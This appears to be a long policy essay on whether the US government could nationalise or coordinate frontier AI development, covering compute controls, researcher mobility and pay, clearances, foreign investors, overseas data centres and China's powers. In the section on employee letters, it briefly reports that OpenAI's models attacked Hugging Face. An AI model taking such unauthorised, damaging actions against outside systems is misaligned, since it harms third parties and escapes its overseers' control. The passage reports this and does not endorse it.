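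This is a strong argument that a state could block training and count computing, and probably the strongest for thinking that it could control AGI development, but both methods have limits. Chip counts show how much computing a developer could have done, but not what it did. At Rainier, the same machines served customers by day and trained models by night. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model produces huge numbers of answers in both cases. Each of Anthropic's suppliers also sees only part of its computing, so officials would have to combine records from all of them. A fixed computing threshold becomes less useful as better methods let developers achieve the same results with fewer operations. Blocking new training also wouldn't stop a thief from using a finished model they had already copied.

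Control of chips helps a government least with running research. Even if it assigned every advanced chip in the country to one project, someone would still have to decide which experiments to run, notice when a training run was going wrong and work out why. Developers also have to do many smaller runs before a large one, to find out which methods still work at a larger scale. Berg and Ho said their estimate might be too optimistic partly because these steps have to happen in order and more chips can't replace all of them. They thought such work might partly explain why GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, took more time and human effort than expected.

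## Researchers who can leave

Most of the people who run experiments at a frontier developer are ordinary employees who can resign at any time, so a government that seized the company could still lose them.

### Unwritten know-how and the right to change jobs

Researchers learn which data a team threw away, which experiments failed and what to change in the next model, and much of this never reaches a paper or the code. Few people have had the chance to learn it. In *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*, 이 quotes a recruiter who estimated that 1,000 people worldwide, or 2,000 at most, can build a large model and bring it into use. Recruiters gain from making such people sound scarce, but the teams are small. The group that built Apple's main models had 50 to 60 members, and about a dozen key researchers and engineers left Apple's AI organisation in 2025.

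Chinese researchers call this knowledge a model's "recipe". 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that some candidates explain their team's methods in job interviews with competitors.

California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, makes it easy for researchers to change employers. Its law has made most non-compete agreements void since 1872, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business. Since 2024 the ban has also covered agreements that employees signed in other states. Trade-secret law still forbids researchers to take files or pass on confidential methods, but California courts won't keep a researcher out of a new job merely because the researcher would probably use what they know.

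Other places give researchers less freedom to change employers. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some British staff to non-competes of up to a year. Congress could override California's ban on non-competes for people who work on a national project, but a non-compete can only keep researchers from joining a competitor, not make them do good work for the government.

Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai show how quickly a team can move. They left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in late 2024, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI adds Google Gemini co-lead as competition for AI talent intensifies*, and set up OpenAI's Zurich office. By June 2025, about seven months later, they were on their way to Meta. A national project might want to merge all three companies.

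### Meta's offers in 2025

Meta was recruiting for a new "superintelligence" laboratory that summer. According to a Wired report summarised in OODA Loop's *Here’s What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent*, it offered some researchers up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first, and made at least ten very large offers to OpenAI staff. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that a Meta spokesman called such statements false. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) cites press reports of $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, who was 24, and of an offer to Andrew Tulloch that could have reached $1.5 billion.

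Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned Meta down, according to Entrepreneur. He joined the company a few months later anyway.

These offers went to a few people, and the amounts are disputed, so they are a poor guide to ordinary pay. They did lead OpenAI to raise its own pay to keep staff. Meta may not have gained much. Over one year it hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to figures from the data firm People in AI cited by 宁明亮Seerning (2026) in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, though the people who arrived may have been better than those who left.

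The same figures show Anthropic's research staff growing by about 150%, with a median tenure of 0.8 years. The short tenure mostly reflects hiring, not departures. If a staff grows from 100 to 250 in a year, at least 60% of it has been there for less than a year even if nobody quits.

### New laboratories and the moves of 2026

A researcher who doesn't want to work for another large company can start their own company instead. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to do so, and investors now value their company at more than a trillion dollars. The Economist counted 29 AI laboratories founded in two years, which had raised $23 billion between them, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Safe Superintelligence, founded in June 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1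 billion within four months and has now raised about $8 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion.

Researchers can start raising money before their company has a name or a product. In July 2026, an OpenAI researcher, Miles Wang, was negotiating for $200 million at a $2 billion valuation for a drug-discovery business that had neither, according to Dina (2026), in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*.

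Several better-known people changed jobs in the summer of 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) describes most of the moves below, and Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset* covers the August departures.

| Month | Who | Known for | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Andrej Karpathy | Co-founder of OpenAI | Independent work to Anthropic |
| June | Noam Shazeer | Co-lead of Google's Gemini models | Google to OpenAI |
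| June | John Jumper | Nobel prize for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Google to Anthropic |
| July | Lilian Weng | Co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab | Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI |
| August | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le | Much of Google's computing and AI research | Google to their own company, Discovery Loop |

Shazeer's case is the closest parallel to a state takeover. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal with his start-up, Character.AI, mainly to get him and his team back. It did not buy the company. He left again in under two years. A government that seized a developer would have paid for the company, and the company's best researchers could leave even sooner.

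Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion within four months of its launch and has 43 people, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean’s AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026). Google could not keep the founders, but it invested in their company and rents computers to them, as The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind’s top researchers* (2026) explains. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell about 4% on the day of the announcement. Demis Hassabis also gave up running Google DeepMind that day, and the next Gemini model was late, so investors were not reacting only to the founders' departure.

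Staff have the most power when they threaten to leave together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors brought him back and stepped down. Microsoft had offered to hire all of the employees, and it had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so they could have carried on with much the same work.

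A government could make such a threat harder to carry out. Microsoft sells a great deal to federal agencies, so it might not hire an entire workforce against the government's wishes. If a national project also controlled most of the country's AI chips, people who left could not easily train a competing model in the United States. But they could still leave the project to go abroad, retire on their shares or work in another field.

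### What the government can pay

British companies have to file accounts, so OpenAI's London subsidiary provides an unusually good figure for average pay at a frontier developer. It averaged 110 employees in 2025 and recorded $116.6 million in salaries and $225.1 million in shares, or about $3.1 million per employee, according to Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). This average includes sales and policy staff, so researchers probably earn more.

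In 2026 most federal employees can't earn a salary above $197,200. Average pay at OpenAI's London office was almost 16 times that, or more than five times excluding shares. Agencies can pay more for a few critical jobs, but anything above about $250,000 generally needs the president's approval.

A core team of 300 researchers, in line with Leopold Aschenbrenner's "few hundred", would cost $930 million a year at OpenAI's average London pay and $59 million at the federal pay limit. The government could afford the difference of about $870 million. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for research and internal use in six months, so matching industry pay would add about 7% to the cost of a project with a similar computing bill.

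The pay rules are a bigger problem than the cost, but a contractor could avoid many of them, as the University of California did at Los Alamos. When the government reimburses a contractor's costs, it normally covers less than $700,000 a year for any one employee, though agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. This limit does not apply to fixed-price contracts.

Shares are harder to replace. It is a crime for federal employees to work on matters in which they have a financial interest without a waiver, so a researcher with OpenAI stock might have to sell it before joining a government laboratory. Staff who stayed at a company after the state seized it could keep their shares, but the shares would lose value if the state stopped the company from selling its best models. About two-thirds of pay at OpenAI's London office came in shares, so a takeover could amount to a large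 pay cut even if salaries stayed the same.

### Citizenship, clearances and visas

Many of the researchers a project would need come from abroad. The most widely used figures are from MacroPolo, a former think tank that traced researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those in the 2022 data who worked at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, so about 63% had begun their studies abroad. These figures are several years old and cover only people who publish, while frontier developers increasingly avoid publishing. A first degree also doesn't establish citizenship. But more recent hiring looks similar. All 11 researchers Meta announced for its new laboratory in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The New York Times.

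A secret project would affect these people differently depending on their legal status.

| Status | Security clearance | Controlled technology in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen, by birth or naturalisation | Eligible after an investigation | No licence needed |
| Permanent resident (green card) | Not eligible; rare exceptions for limited access | Normally no licence needed |
| Temporary visa | Not eligible; rare exceptions for limited access | Employer may need a licence, depending on nationality |

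Export rules on AI research would therefore be much less disruptive than classification. A developer could apply for licences and move a few people to other work, though the June restrictions on Anthropic's models showed that the government can impose tighter limits at short notice. If the work became classified, even green-card holders who had lived in America for years would usually have to leave the project. Naturalised citizens could stay, but investigators would ask about their relatives abroad. A Top Secret clearance also often takes most of a year.

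Suppose a third of the 300 researchers were not citizens. The project would lose 100 people on its first day, some of whom would know things nobody else did. It might also lose citizens who wouldn't work without them.

Visas can tie researchers to their employers, because someone on a common work visa who leaves a job usually has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. If the government removed such people from a project, they could take their knowledge abroad, sometimes to China. The alternative is to give them permanent residence or citizenship faster. The law already lets the CIA bring in up to 100 people a year as permanent residents, counting their families. Another provision lets people who have made an extraordinary contribution to national security skip the usual wait for citizenship, but only five a year. Congress would have to expand both a great deal. But recent policy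 has made it harder to hire from abroad. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for skilled foreign workers.

### Employees who object, and employees who ask for rules

Researchers can also influence a project without leaving. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew its contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon found other suppliers, and Maven grew. Google dropped the promise in February 2025 and has since reportedly accepted classified military work.

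The government lost one supplier for some years because of the protest. A national project that depended on all the leading developers at once would have fewer alternatives if staff at one of them revolted. But employers now tolerate protest less. Google dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after demonstrations against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

In a 2024 letter, current and former employees of several developers also called for an anonymous way to warn regulators about risks and an end to agreements that stopped them from speaking out (Engadget, *Former OpenAI, Google and Anthropic workers are asking AI companies*).

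A much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatures at first and more than 1,200 by the next day. An unofficial copy of the early list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) lists 533 people at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. OpenAI's signatories were about 8% of its roughly 4,000 employees.

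The employees who signed the open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They were particularly concerned about AI that designs its successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that the companies want a neutral party to verify that all of them have slowed down.

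Some of the people a state programme would need already want the government to do more. But they asked it to slow AI development, whereas the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted it to race China. A project with credible safety rules might attract some of the signatories, while one that existed only to beat China might drive some of them away.

The letter is weak evidence of what researchers would do, because signing it carried little risk. Dario Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, so employees at those companies were hardly defying their bosses. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, the signatories did not threaten to resign. One signatory, Jacob Coxon, did later leave Anthropic over the dangers of AI.

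### The physicists who joined

Leading scientists have left good jobs for a secret state project before. Los Alamos recruited many of the best physicists in the country and paid the academics roughly what they had earned at their universities. The government also found ways to employ foreign scientists. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942.

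The scientists at Los Alamos nevertheless won an important concession. The Army had planned to make them officers, but it dropped the plan after several objected. Robert Bacher, one of the laboratory's senior physicists, accepted his post in a letter that also served as his resignation, effective the day Los Alamos became a military installation. He stayed because it never became one. Modern AI researchers could bargain in the same way, with far more money behind them.

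Most of the physicists also believed they were racing Nazi Germany. Their country was at war, and the younger men might otherwise have been drafted. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, Joseph Rotblat left the project. Almost no one else did, which suggests that people tend to stay once they are deep in the work. A war over Taiwan might produce a similar willingness to serve, but a general fear of Chinese progress would probably motivate fewer people.

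A sense of mission can keep researchers from leaving in peacetime too. At least one senior OpenAI researcher turned down the post of chief scientist at Meta during the 2025 recruiting drive. But that sense of mission may not survive a change of owner. Someone who joined Anthropic because they trusted its founders has no obvious reason to trust the defense secretary who called the company a security risk. Anthropic's hold on its staff may also be weakening. 凤凰网 reports that Amodei warned employees that more and more recruits were coming for the money. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company's S-1 lists the possible loss of key staff among the risks to investors.

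The government may not need researchers to give up their jobs. In 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer, as part-time officers. Part-time advisers could help officials understand a model, but they could not run a training project that needs attention at all hours.

### When AI does the research

Automation could reduce a government's dependence on researchers who can leave more than any pay scheme could. If models can design and run most experiments, a government that seized a developer's weights and computers would be able to continue much of its research even if the staff resigned. Automated research also leaves better records. A researcher may remember a failed experiment without writing it down, but a company can log everything its agents try, so a new owner could learn more of the developer's methods from its files.

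Some of this is already happening. Nolan notes that by June, Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic added to its software. Discovery Loop claims to have run more than 5,000 "automatic improvement cycles", in which AI agents improve its models and infrastructure. It also says each employee is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations Dean knows. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) points out that the company gave no data to support the productivity claim.

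If the claim is even partly true, leaving also becomes easier. With a tenfold gain, 43 people could do the work of 430, so a small group that left a state project could become a serious competitor much sooner, if it could get the chips. Each researcher also matters more while people still do the work that machines can't. Vinyals, one of Discovery Loop's founders, said current models are not "super strong" at coming up with new ideas to try.

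The companies are still competing hard for people who can build automated researchers. Lilian Weng announced on 27 July that she was exhausted and was leaving Thinking Machines Lab. Two days later, she was reported to be joining OpenAI to lead its work on AI that improves itself. A government that took over a developer this year would depend on people like her. If their work succeeds, a government that waited a few years might need far fewer of them, though it would still want some who could judge whether the automated research was sound.

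## Foreign investors, data centres and customers

If the US government took over a developer and persuaded its researchers to stay, it would still have to deal with other governments. Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore own shares in American developers through state funds, and some of the developers' computers, researchers and customers are abroad. Foreign governments can withhold money, land or access to their markets, and they enforce their own laws within their borders, but they cannot exempt an American company from American law.

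### What foreign shareholders own

MGX, which Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 to invest in AI, holds shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and invested in Elon Musk's xAI before SpaceX acquired it. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) invested in Anthropic and xAI. GIC, one of Singapore's state funds, co-led Anthropic's fundraising in February 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company with private shareholders, made the largest foreign investment, which was in OpenAI.

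| Investor | Holding | Size | Formal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | OpenAI | About 11% at the end of 2025, more since | Can't elect directors, whom the OpenAI Foundation appoints |
| SoftBank | Stargate | Reportedly 40% | Its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, chairs the venture |
| MGX | OpenAI | Minority stake | Can't elect directors |
| MGX | Stargate | Reportedly $7 billion pledged | Junior partner |
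| MGX and QIA | Anthropic | Minority stakes | Founders hold 50.1% of ordinary votes |
| MGX and QIA | SpaceX, through xAI | Minority stakes | Musk controls the company |

These shares carry few votes. A fund that owned 2% of Anthropic's Class A shares would have about 1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and no say over the four directors chosen by the company's trust. A foreign fund could also gain votes by buying shares from Amazon or Google. Both hold non-voting shares, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that these generally become voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer.

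Investors can also get influence by attaching conditions to their money. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise its business by the end of the year. OpenAI reorganised in October. It had its own reasons to do so, but few minority shareholders can threaten to withhold that much money.

OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced Stargate, a joint venture, at the White House in January 2025. They planned to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres by 2029. OpenAI and SoftBank reportedly pledged $19 billion each, and Oracle and MGX $7 billion each. These pledges total $52 billion, about a tenth of the plan, with the rest to come from other investors and loans. OpenAI runs the operations and SoftBank is responsible for the financing, so SoftBank, a foreign company, can affect how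 fast the data centres are built without any control over the models that run in them.

### What the investment committee can review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. It can impose conditions, but only the president can prohibit a deal.

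CFIUS can always examine a deal that gives a foreigner control of an American company. Control here means the power to decide important matters, which an investor can have with much less than half the shares. A purely passive holding of 10% or less normally falls outside this test.

A 2018 law extended the committee's reach to some smaller holdings in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The size of these holdings doesn't matter. CFIUS can review one if the investor gets any of the following:

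- a board seat, or the right to nominate a director or send an observer
- access to technical information that is not public
- a part in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares

A fund that buys 1% of a developer and gets a briefing on its training methods could therefore face a review, while a fund that buys 5% and gets only votes and financial reports might not.

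It is also unclear whether a frontier model counts as critical technology, because the definition relies on export-control lists. The abandoned January 2025 rule on model weights would have settled the question for the largest closed models. A developer may still qualify because it holds personal data on its users.

CFIUS doesn't review some foreign ties at all, including ordinary loans, sales of AI services to foreign customers and data centres that an American company rents abroad. It also can't do much about an investor's hint that it may join the next funding round, because the hint gives the investor no legal right.

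CFIUS can look into deals that nobody reported to it, even after they close. In 2025 it investigated 90 of these, opened 62 formal inquiries and told the parties to file in nine cases, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS Annual Report To Congress, CY 2025*. In 2023, Saudi Aramco's venture capital firm had to sell its stake in an AI chip start-up backed by Sam Altman (Martin, 2026, *Gulf funds may be getting their wish for fast-track US deals*). The committee keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders seldom know whether it has looked at a particular holding in OpenAI or Anthropic.

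Recent policy has made the committee less likely to attach conditions. It reviewed 347 transactions in 2025, two of which the president prohibited. It reached agreements to reduce security risks in about 7% of full filings, down from 23% in 2022, according to National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*. Officials had 234 agreements and sets of conditions to monitor but made only 40 site visits, half as many as the year before. For AI developers, the decline in conditions may matter more than the number of prohibitions, because a condition can let a company take foreign money while keeping the investor away from its research.

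Gulf funds had complained that reviews were slow and hard to predict. The Treasury has responded with a "Known Investor" programme that lets frequent investors supply information in advance. Arnold & Porter's *Treasury Department Provides Additional Information & Requests Feedback* (2026) lists the proposed criteria, which include an investor's ties to China and five other US adversaries. If officials apply them strictly, a fund that wants fast US approval will have a reason to limit its Chinese business.

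### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In a message leaked in July 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. He now accepted that Anthropic would "enrich dictators", and wrote that refusing ever to benefit a bad person was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

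Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* reports that his reason was competition: he thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without some of the region's available capital, which he put at $100 billion or more. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. But Abu Dhabi had become a part-owner that same year, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold about $500 million of its Anthropic shares to a company linked to Mubadala, another of the emirate's funds.

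Amodei opposed large training centres in the Gulf because they would put part of the AI supply chain in the hands of authoritarian governments. He argued that a narrow investment with purely financial terms, the limit that The American Bazaar quotes from the memo, would not do that. But he recognised that a company hoping for more money in the next round may find it harder to refuse an investor's other requests. He planned to raise what he could while refusing such requests.

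QIA joined Anthropic's next funding round about six weeks later, and MGX followed in February 2026. In hindsight, Anthropic seems to have had less need of their money, since it still had most of its funding unspent in June 2026. But Amodei could not have known in July 2025 that revenue would grow so fast or that other investors would be so eager.

In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper calling on democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, points out that the paper did not mention Abu Dhabi's stake in the company. This is a fair charge of inconsistency, but it is not evidence that Abu Dhabi has influenced any of Anthropic's decisions, and no such case is publicly known.

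### Whose law applies in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a plan for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with up to five gigawatts of power. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

The land and the building are under Emirati law. The UAE's courts can settle disputes over the lease, its police can enter the building, and its government can cut off the power or take over the site.

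US export rules still apply to chips after delivery. Anyone who resells them, or transfers them to another country or a forbidden user, must first get any permission the US government requires. The government can punish a breach by refusing more chips and technical support, or by prosecuting anyone within its reach, but it can't send officers to collect the hardware.

Model weights are the hardest case. OpenAI owns its weights wherever they are stored, and it can encrypt them and try to delete them remotely. No general rule now requires a licence to send them abroad, although the Commerce Department could demand one by letter. American courts can order an American company to hand over data that it controls in another country. Emirati authorities could give the opposite order to staff at the data centre, who would be the ones facing arrest. Saudi Arabia proposed one solution in a 2025 draft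 law, which would place certain data centres in the kingdom under a foreign country's law. Such an arrangement depends on the host government honouring it in a crisis.

Washington attached conditions to the Abu Dhabi plan. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, to prevent the diversion of chips, and to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. These would use about 70 megawatts, at roughly two kilowatts per chip including cooling, or 7% of Stargate UAE's planned gigawatt. Approving chips in batches lets American officials check how the last batch was used before they allow the next.

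Export conditions do not protect data centres from physical attack. In March 2026, during the Iran war, drones damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. A national project that kept model weights or essential computing in the Gulf would need to defend them there.

Many other overseas projects are still only plans. In October 2025 OpenAI and a partner signed a letter of intent for a site in Patagonia costing up to $25 billion, but by May 2026 they had not formally applied for Argentina's investment incentives. The US government could also stop projects like this. Anthropic has warned that future export controls on chips "could limit where we or our partners are able to build data centers" (IANS, *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*).

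### Customers, regulators and laboratories abroad

Business Standard reported that nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from the United States, so a little over a third came from other countries. If that share was the same in October 2026, foreign customers were then paying Anthropic at a rate of about $27 billion a year.

A developer that wants European customers must follow European rules, even if its headquarters are elsewhere. The European Commission can request information from the developer, require it to reduce a serious risk from a general-purpose model, or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market, but it can't make a company sell a model there. These rules also exempt AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a model that the US government reserved for its armed forces would mostly fall outside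 them.

The conflict would arise if the government classified the methods behind a model and the developer sold a weaker version in Europe. The European Commission might ask for documents that the company could not lawfully show to a foreigner. The company could then risk prosecution in the United States, risk a large fine in Europe, or leave the European market, and it would probably leave.

Companies already face a smaller version of this problem with customers' data. An American court can demand records that a US company stores in Europe, while European privacy law restricts handing them over on a foreign court's order alone.

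Developers would find it harder to give up foreign laboratories than foreign sales. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and both it and Meta have researchers in Paris. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets British ministers review and block changes of control over British AI companies, as well as deals that transfer valuable ideas, information or techniques. If the US government took over Google, or told it to transfer DeepMind's research to a state project, Britain would have legal grounds to intervene.

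France has an older and blunter law, dating from 1968, which makes it a crime for French citizens and residents to give foreign authorities certain technical or commercial information if this could harm France's security or essential economic interests. The penalty is modest, up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, and prosecutions have been rare. But a researcher in Paris whose employer asked for files on behalf of the Pentagon would have good reason to consult a lawyer before handing them over.

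Most of these researchers would also be ineligible for an American security clearance. A secret project would either leave them out or depend on an agreement between governments, like the one that brought British scientists into the Manhattan Project.

### If Washington reserved the best model

Suppose Congress let the president reserve a developer's best model for the US government and approved American users, and he did so. The developer has shareholders in the Gulf, Japan and Singapore, serves customers from data centres in Abu Dhabi, and employs researchers in London and Paris.

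| Who objects | Ground | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf funds | Their shares lose value | Sue in US courts, refuse to invest again |
| SoftBank and GIC | The same, plus treaties that protect their investments | Ask their governments for help; GIC might also seek arbitration |
| UAE government | The campus was meant to run leading models | Delay investment in the US, buy more from China |
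| Foreign customers | Broken contracts | Claim damages, switch supplier |
| European Commission | Unequal access for European firms | Trade pressure; no power to demand the model |
| Britain and France | Research done in their countries | Block transfers, prosecute people who hand over files |

The shareholders would struggle in court. The Fifth Amendment protects the property of foreigners from friendly countries, but the shareholders would still own their shares, and a court might hold that any claim belonged to the company. They would also find it hard to argue that the order was a surprise, because after the June 2026 export restrictions, Fortune (2026) questioned whether investors had allowed for the risk that the US government would shut off Anthropic's main product overnight.

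Treaties would help some investors more than others. A 1953 treaty between the United States and Japan requires prompt and just compensation when either country takes property belonging to the other's companies. The 2004 US trade agreement with Singapore lets investors take some disputes to arbitration. Both agreements make exceptions for essential security, and the US government would rely on those exceptions. The United States has no comparable investment treaty with the UAE or Qatar.

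Customers would have trouble too, because their contracts usually let developers suspend a service to comply with the law. A company acting under the Defense Production Act has some protection from damages claims in American courts, but a European court applying Irish law might not recognise that protection.

The host governments' objections could delay the project more. If the best model already ran in Abu Dhabi, the developer would have to remove its weights from a building it does not own. An order issued before the model left the United States would avoid this. If part of the next model's design existed only in London, the project would need British cooperation to get it. The developer could avoid that only if its staff had worked entirely in America from the start.

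None of these objectors could veto the order. In June Anthropic put compliance with American export rules ahead of all its customers. A developer with its founders, headquarters and most of its computers in the United States will nearly always put the US government first. Foreign ties make that choice more damaging, and part of the damage falls on the government, which would need the same partners' money, sites and cooperation afterwards.

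### Whether foreign ties extend American influence

Supporters of these ties think Washington gains more control than it gives up, because a country that builds its AI industry on American chips and models needs American permission to keep it growing.

American officials worried that the Emirati AI company G42's links to China would expose advanced technology to Beijing. In 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to assess Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in NDTV Profit's *AI Cold War*. The assessment turned into a back channel between the two governments. G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, strengthened its compliance rules and reduced its use of Chinese technology. In return, the Biden administration let the UAE have advanced chips under strict security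 conditions. The Trump administration later eased some of those conditions for a time. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board.

Washington would probably have got much less without chips to offer. But its influence is greatest before it delivers them, because they work for years afterwards. After delivery, its influence depends on the partner wanting the next generation of chips and on China having nothing as good to sell. NDTV Profit reports that some US officials thought closer cooperation would strengthen an ally, while others feared giving away a critical advantage without enough protection.

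Influence can also flow the other way. Sheikh Tahnoon negotiates over chips and, as chair of both G42 and MGX, also oversees shareholdings in American developers. In May 2025, the month of the campus announcement, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company said that MGX would use the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, but such an arrangement makes it harder to tell whether the United States eased its conditions because the UAE had met them.

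A national project would put this influence at risk. Foreign governments accept dependence on American AI because they expect to keep getting good models. If Washington kept the best ones for itself, partners would have more reason to fund their own developers or buy from China, and American officials would have less to offer in later negotiations. They could limit the damage by promising allies access to the reserved model from the start, but the model would then have to be protected from spies in each of those countries.

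## China: whether a stronger state coordinates its developers better

The Chinese government can give private companies orders for which an American president would need a new law and probably a court's approval. It also has much more control than Washington over researchers and foreign investors. But it has the same trouble coordinating rival companies, and more trouble obtaining chips. Legal power over companies therefore does not seem enough to direct AI developers and keep their work safe, which suggests that American law is not the main obstacle to national coordination.

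### Who builds and pays for Chinese models

Private companies build nearly all of China's best-known models. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for its research. Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi can pay for AI out of their profits from online shopping, games, video and phones. Start-ups depend on outside investors, who are sometimes also competitors. Alibaba, for example, disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot, the developer of Kimi. Zhipu, or Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. It went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, as did MiniMax.

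The state also invests in developers, often through local governments. In March 2025, city funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) in total in Zhipu. By early 2026, China's internet regulator had registered more than 1,177 generative AI services, nearly a quarter of them from state-linked organisations, according to Harvard's D3 research institute. Many of these services are ordinary applications, so the figure doesn't measure the state's share of frontier development.

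### What the state can do to a developer

Some of Beijing's powers are in published rules. Others are known only from press reports, usually based on unnamed sources.

| Tool | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of public AI services | In force since August 2023 | Published rules |
| Small state shareholdings | 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, 2021 | Company records |
| Review of foreign purchases | Meta's purchase of Manus, April 2026 | Published decision |
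| Limits on American investment | Moonshot and StepFun, spring 2026 | Press reports |
| Limits on travel | Leading AI staff, May 2026; some of their families, September 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Pressure to use Chinese chips | Nvidia's H200, spring 2026 | President Trump's account |
| Export controls on models | Registration since October 2026, licences proposed | Published rule and draft |

A 2010 law also lets the state requisition civilian property, with compensation, once it has declared a national defence mobilisation. The state has never used this law on an AI developer.

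The influence of Party branches and state shareholdings is harder to assess. Chinese companies must allow Communist Party members to organise a branch, but in a private company the branch has no formal vote on products. The state's 1% holding in a ByteDance subsidiary came with one of three board seats, and analysts usually link such holdings to control over news and video. Branches and shareholdings both let officials learn what a company is doing and express displeasure. I know of no public evidence that officials have used either to decide which model a developer trained.

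Registration gives Chinese officials more information than their American counterparts have, but that information is incomplete. A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must describe its algorithm and pass a security assessment, much of which concerns political content. The rules exempt research that is not offered to the public, so they may not cover a powerful model used only by a developer's own staff, as is also the case in the United States. Officials can also lack information about public services. In September the regulator was reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

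Commercial secrecy is still a weaker obstacle in China. Officials can demand answers with less fear of a lawsuit, and developers have fewer secrets from one another because many publish their model weights and detailed papers. They publish mainly to win users, so the state accounts for only part of this difference.

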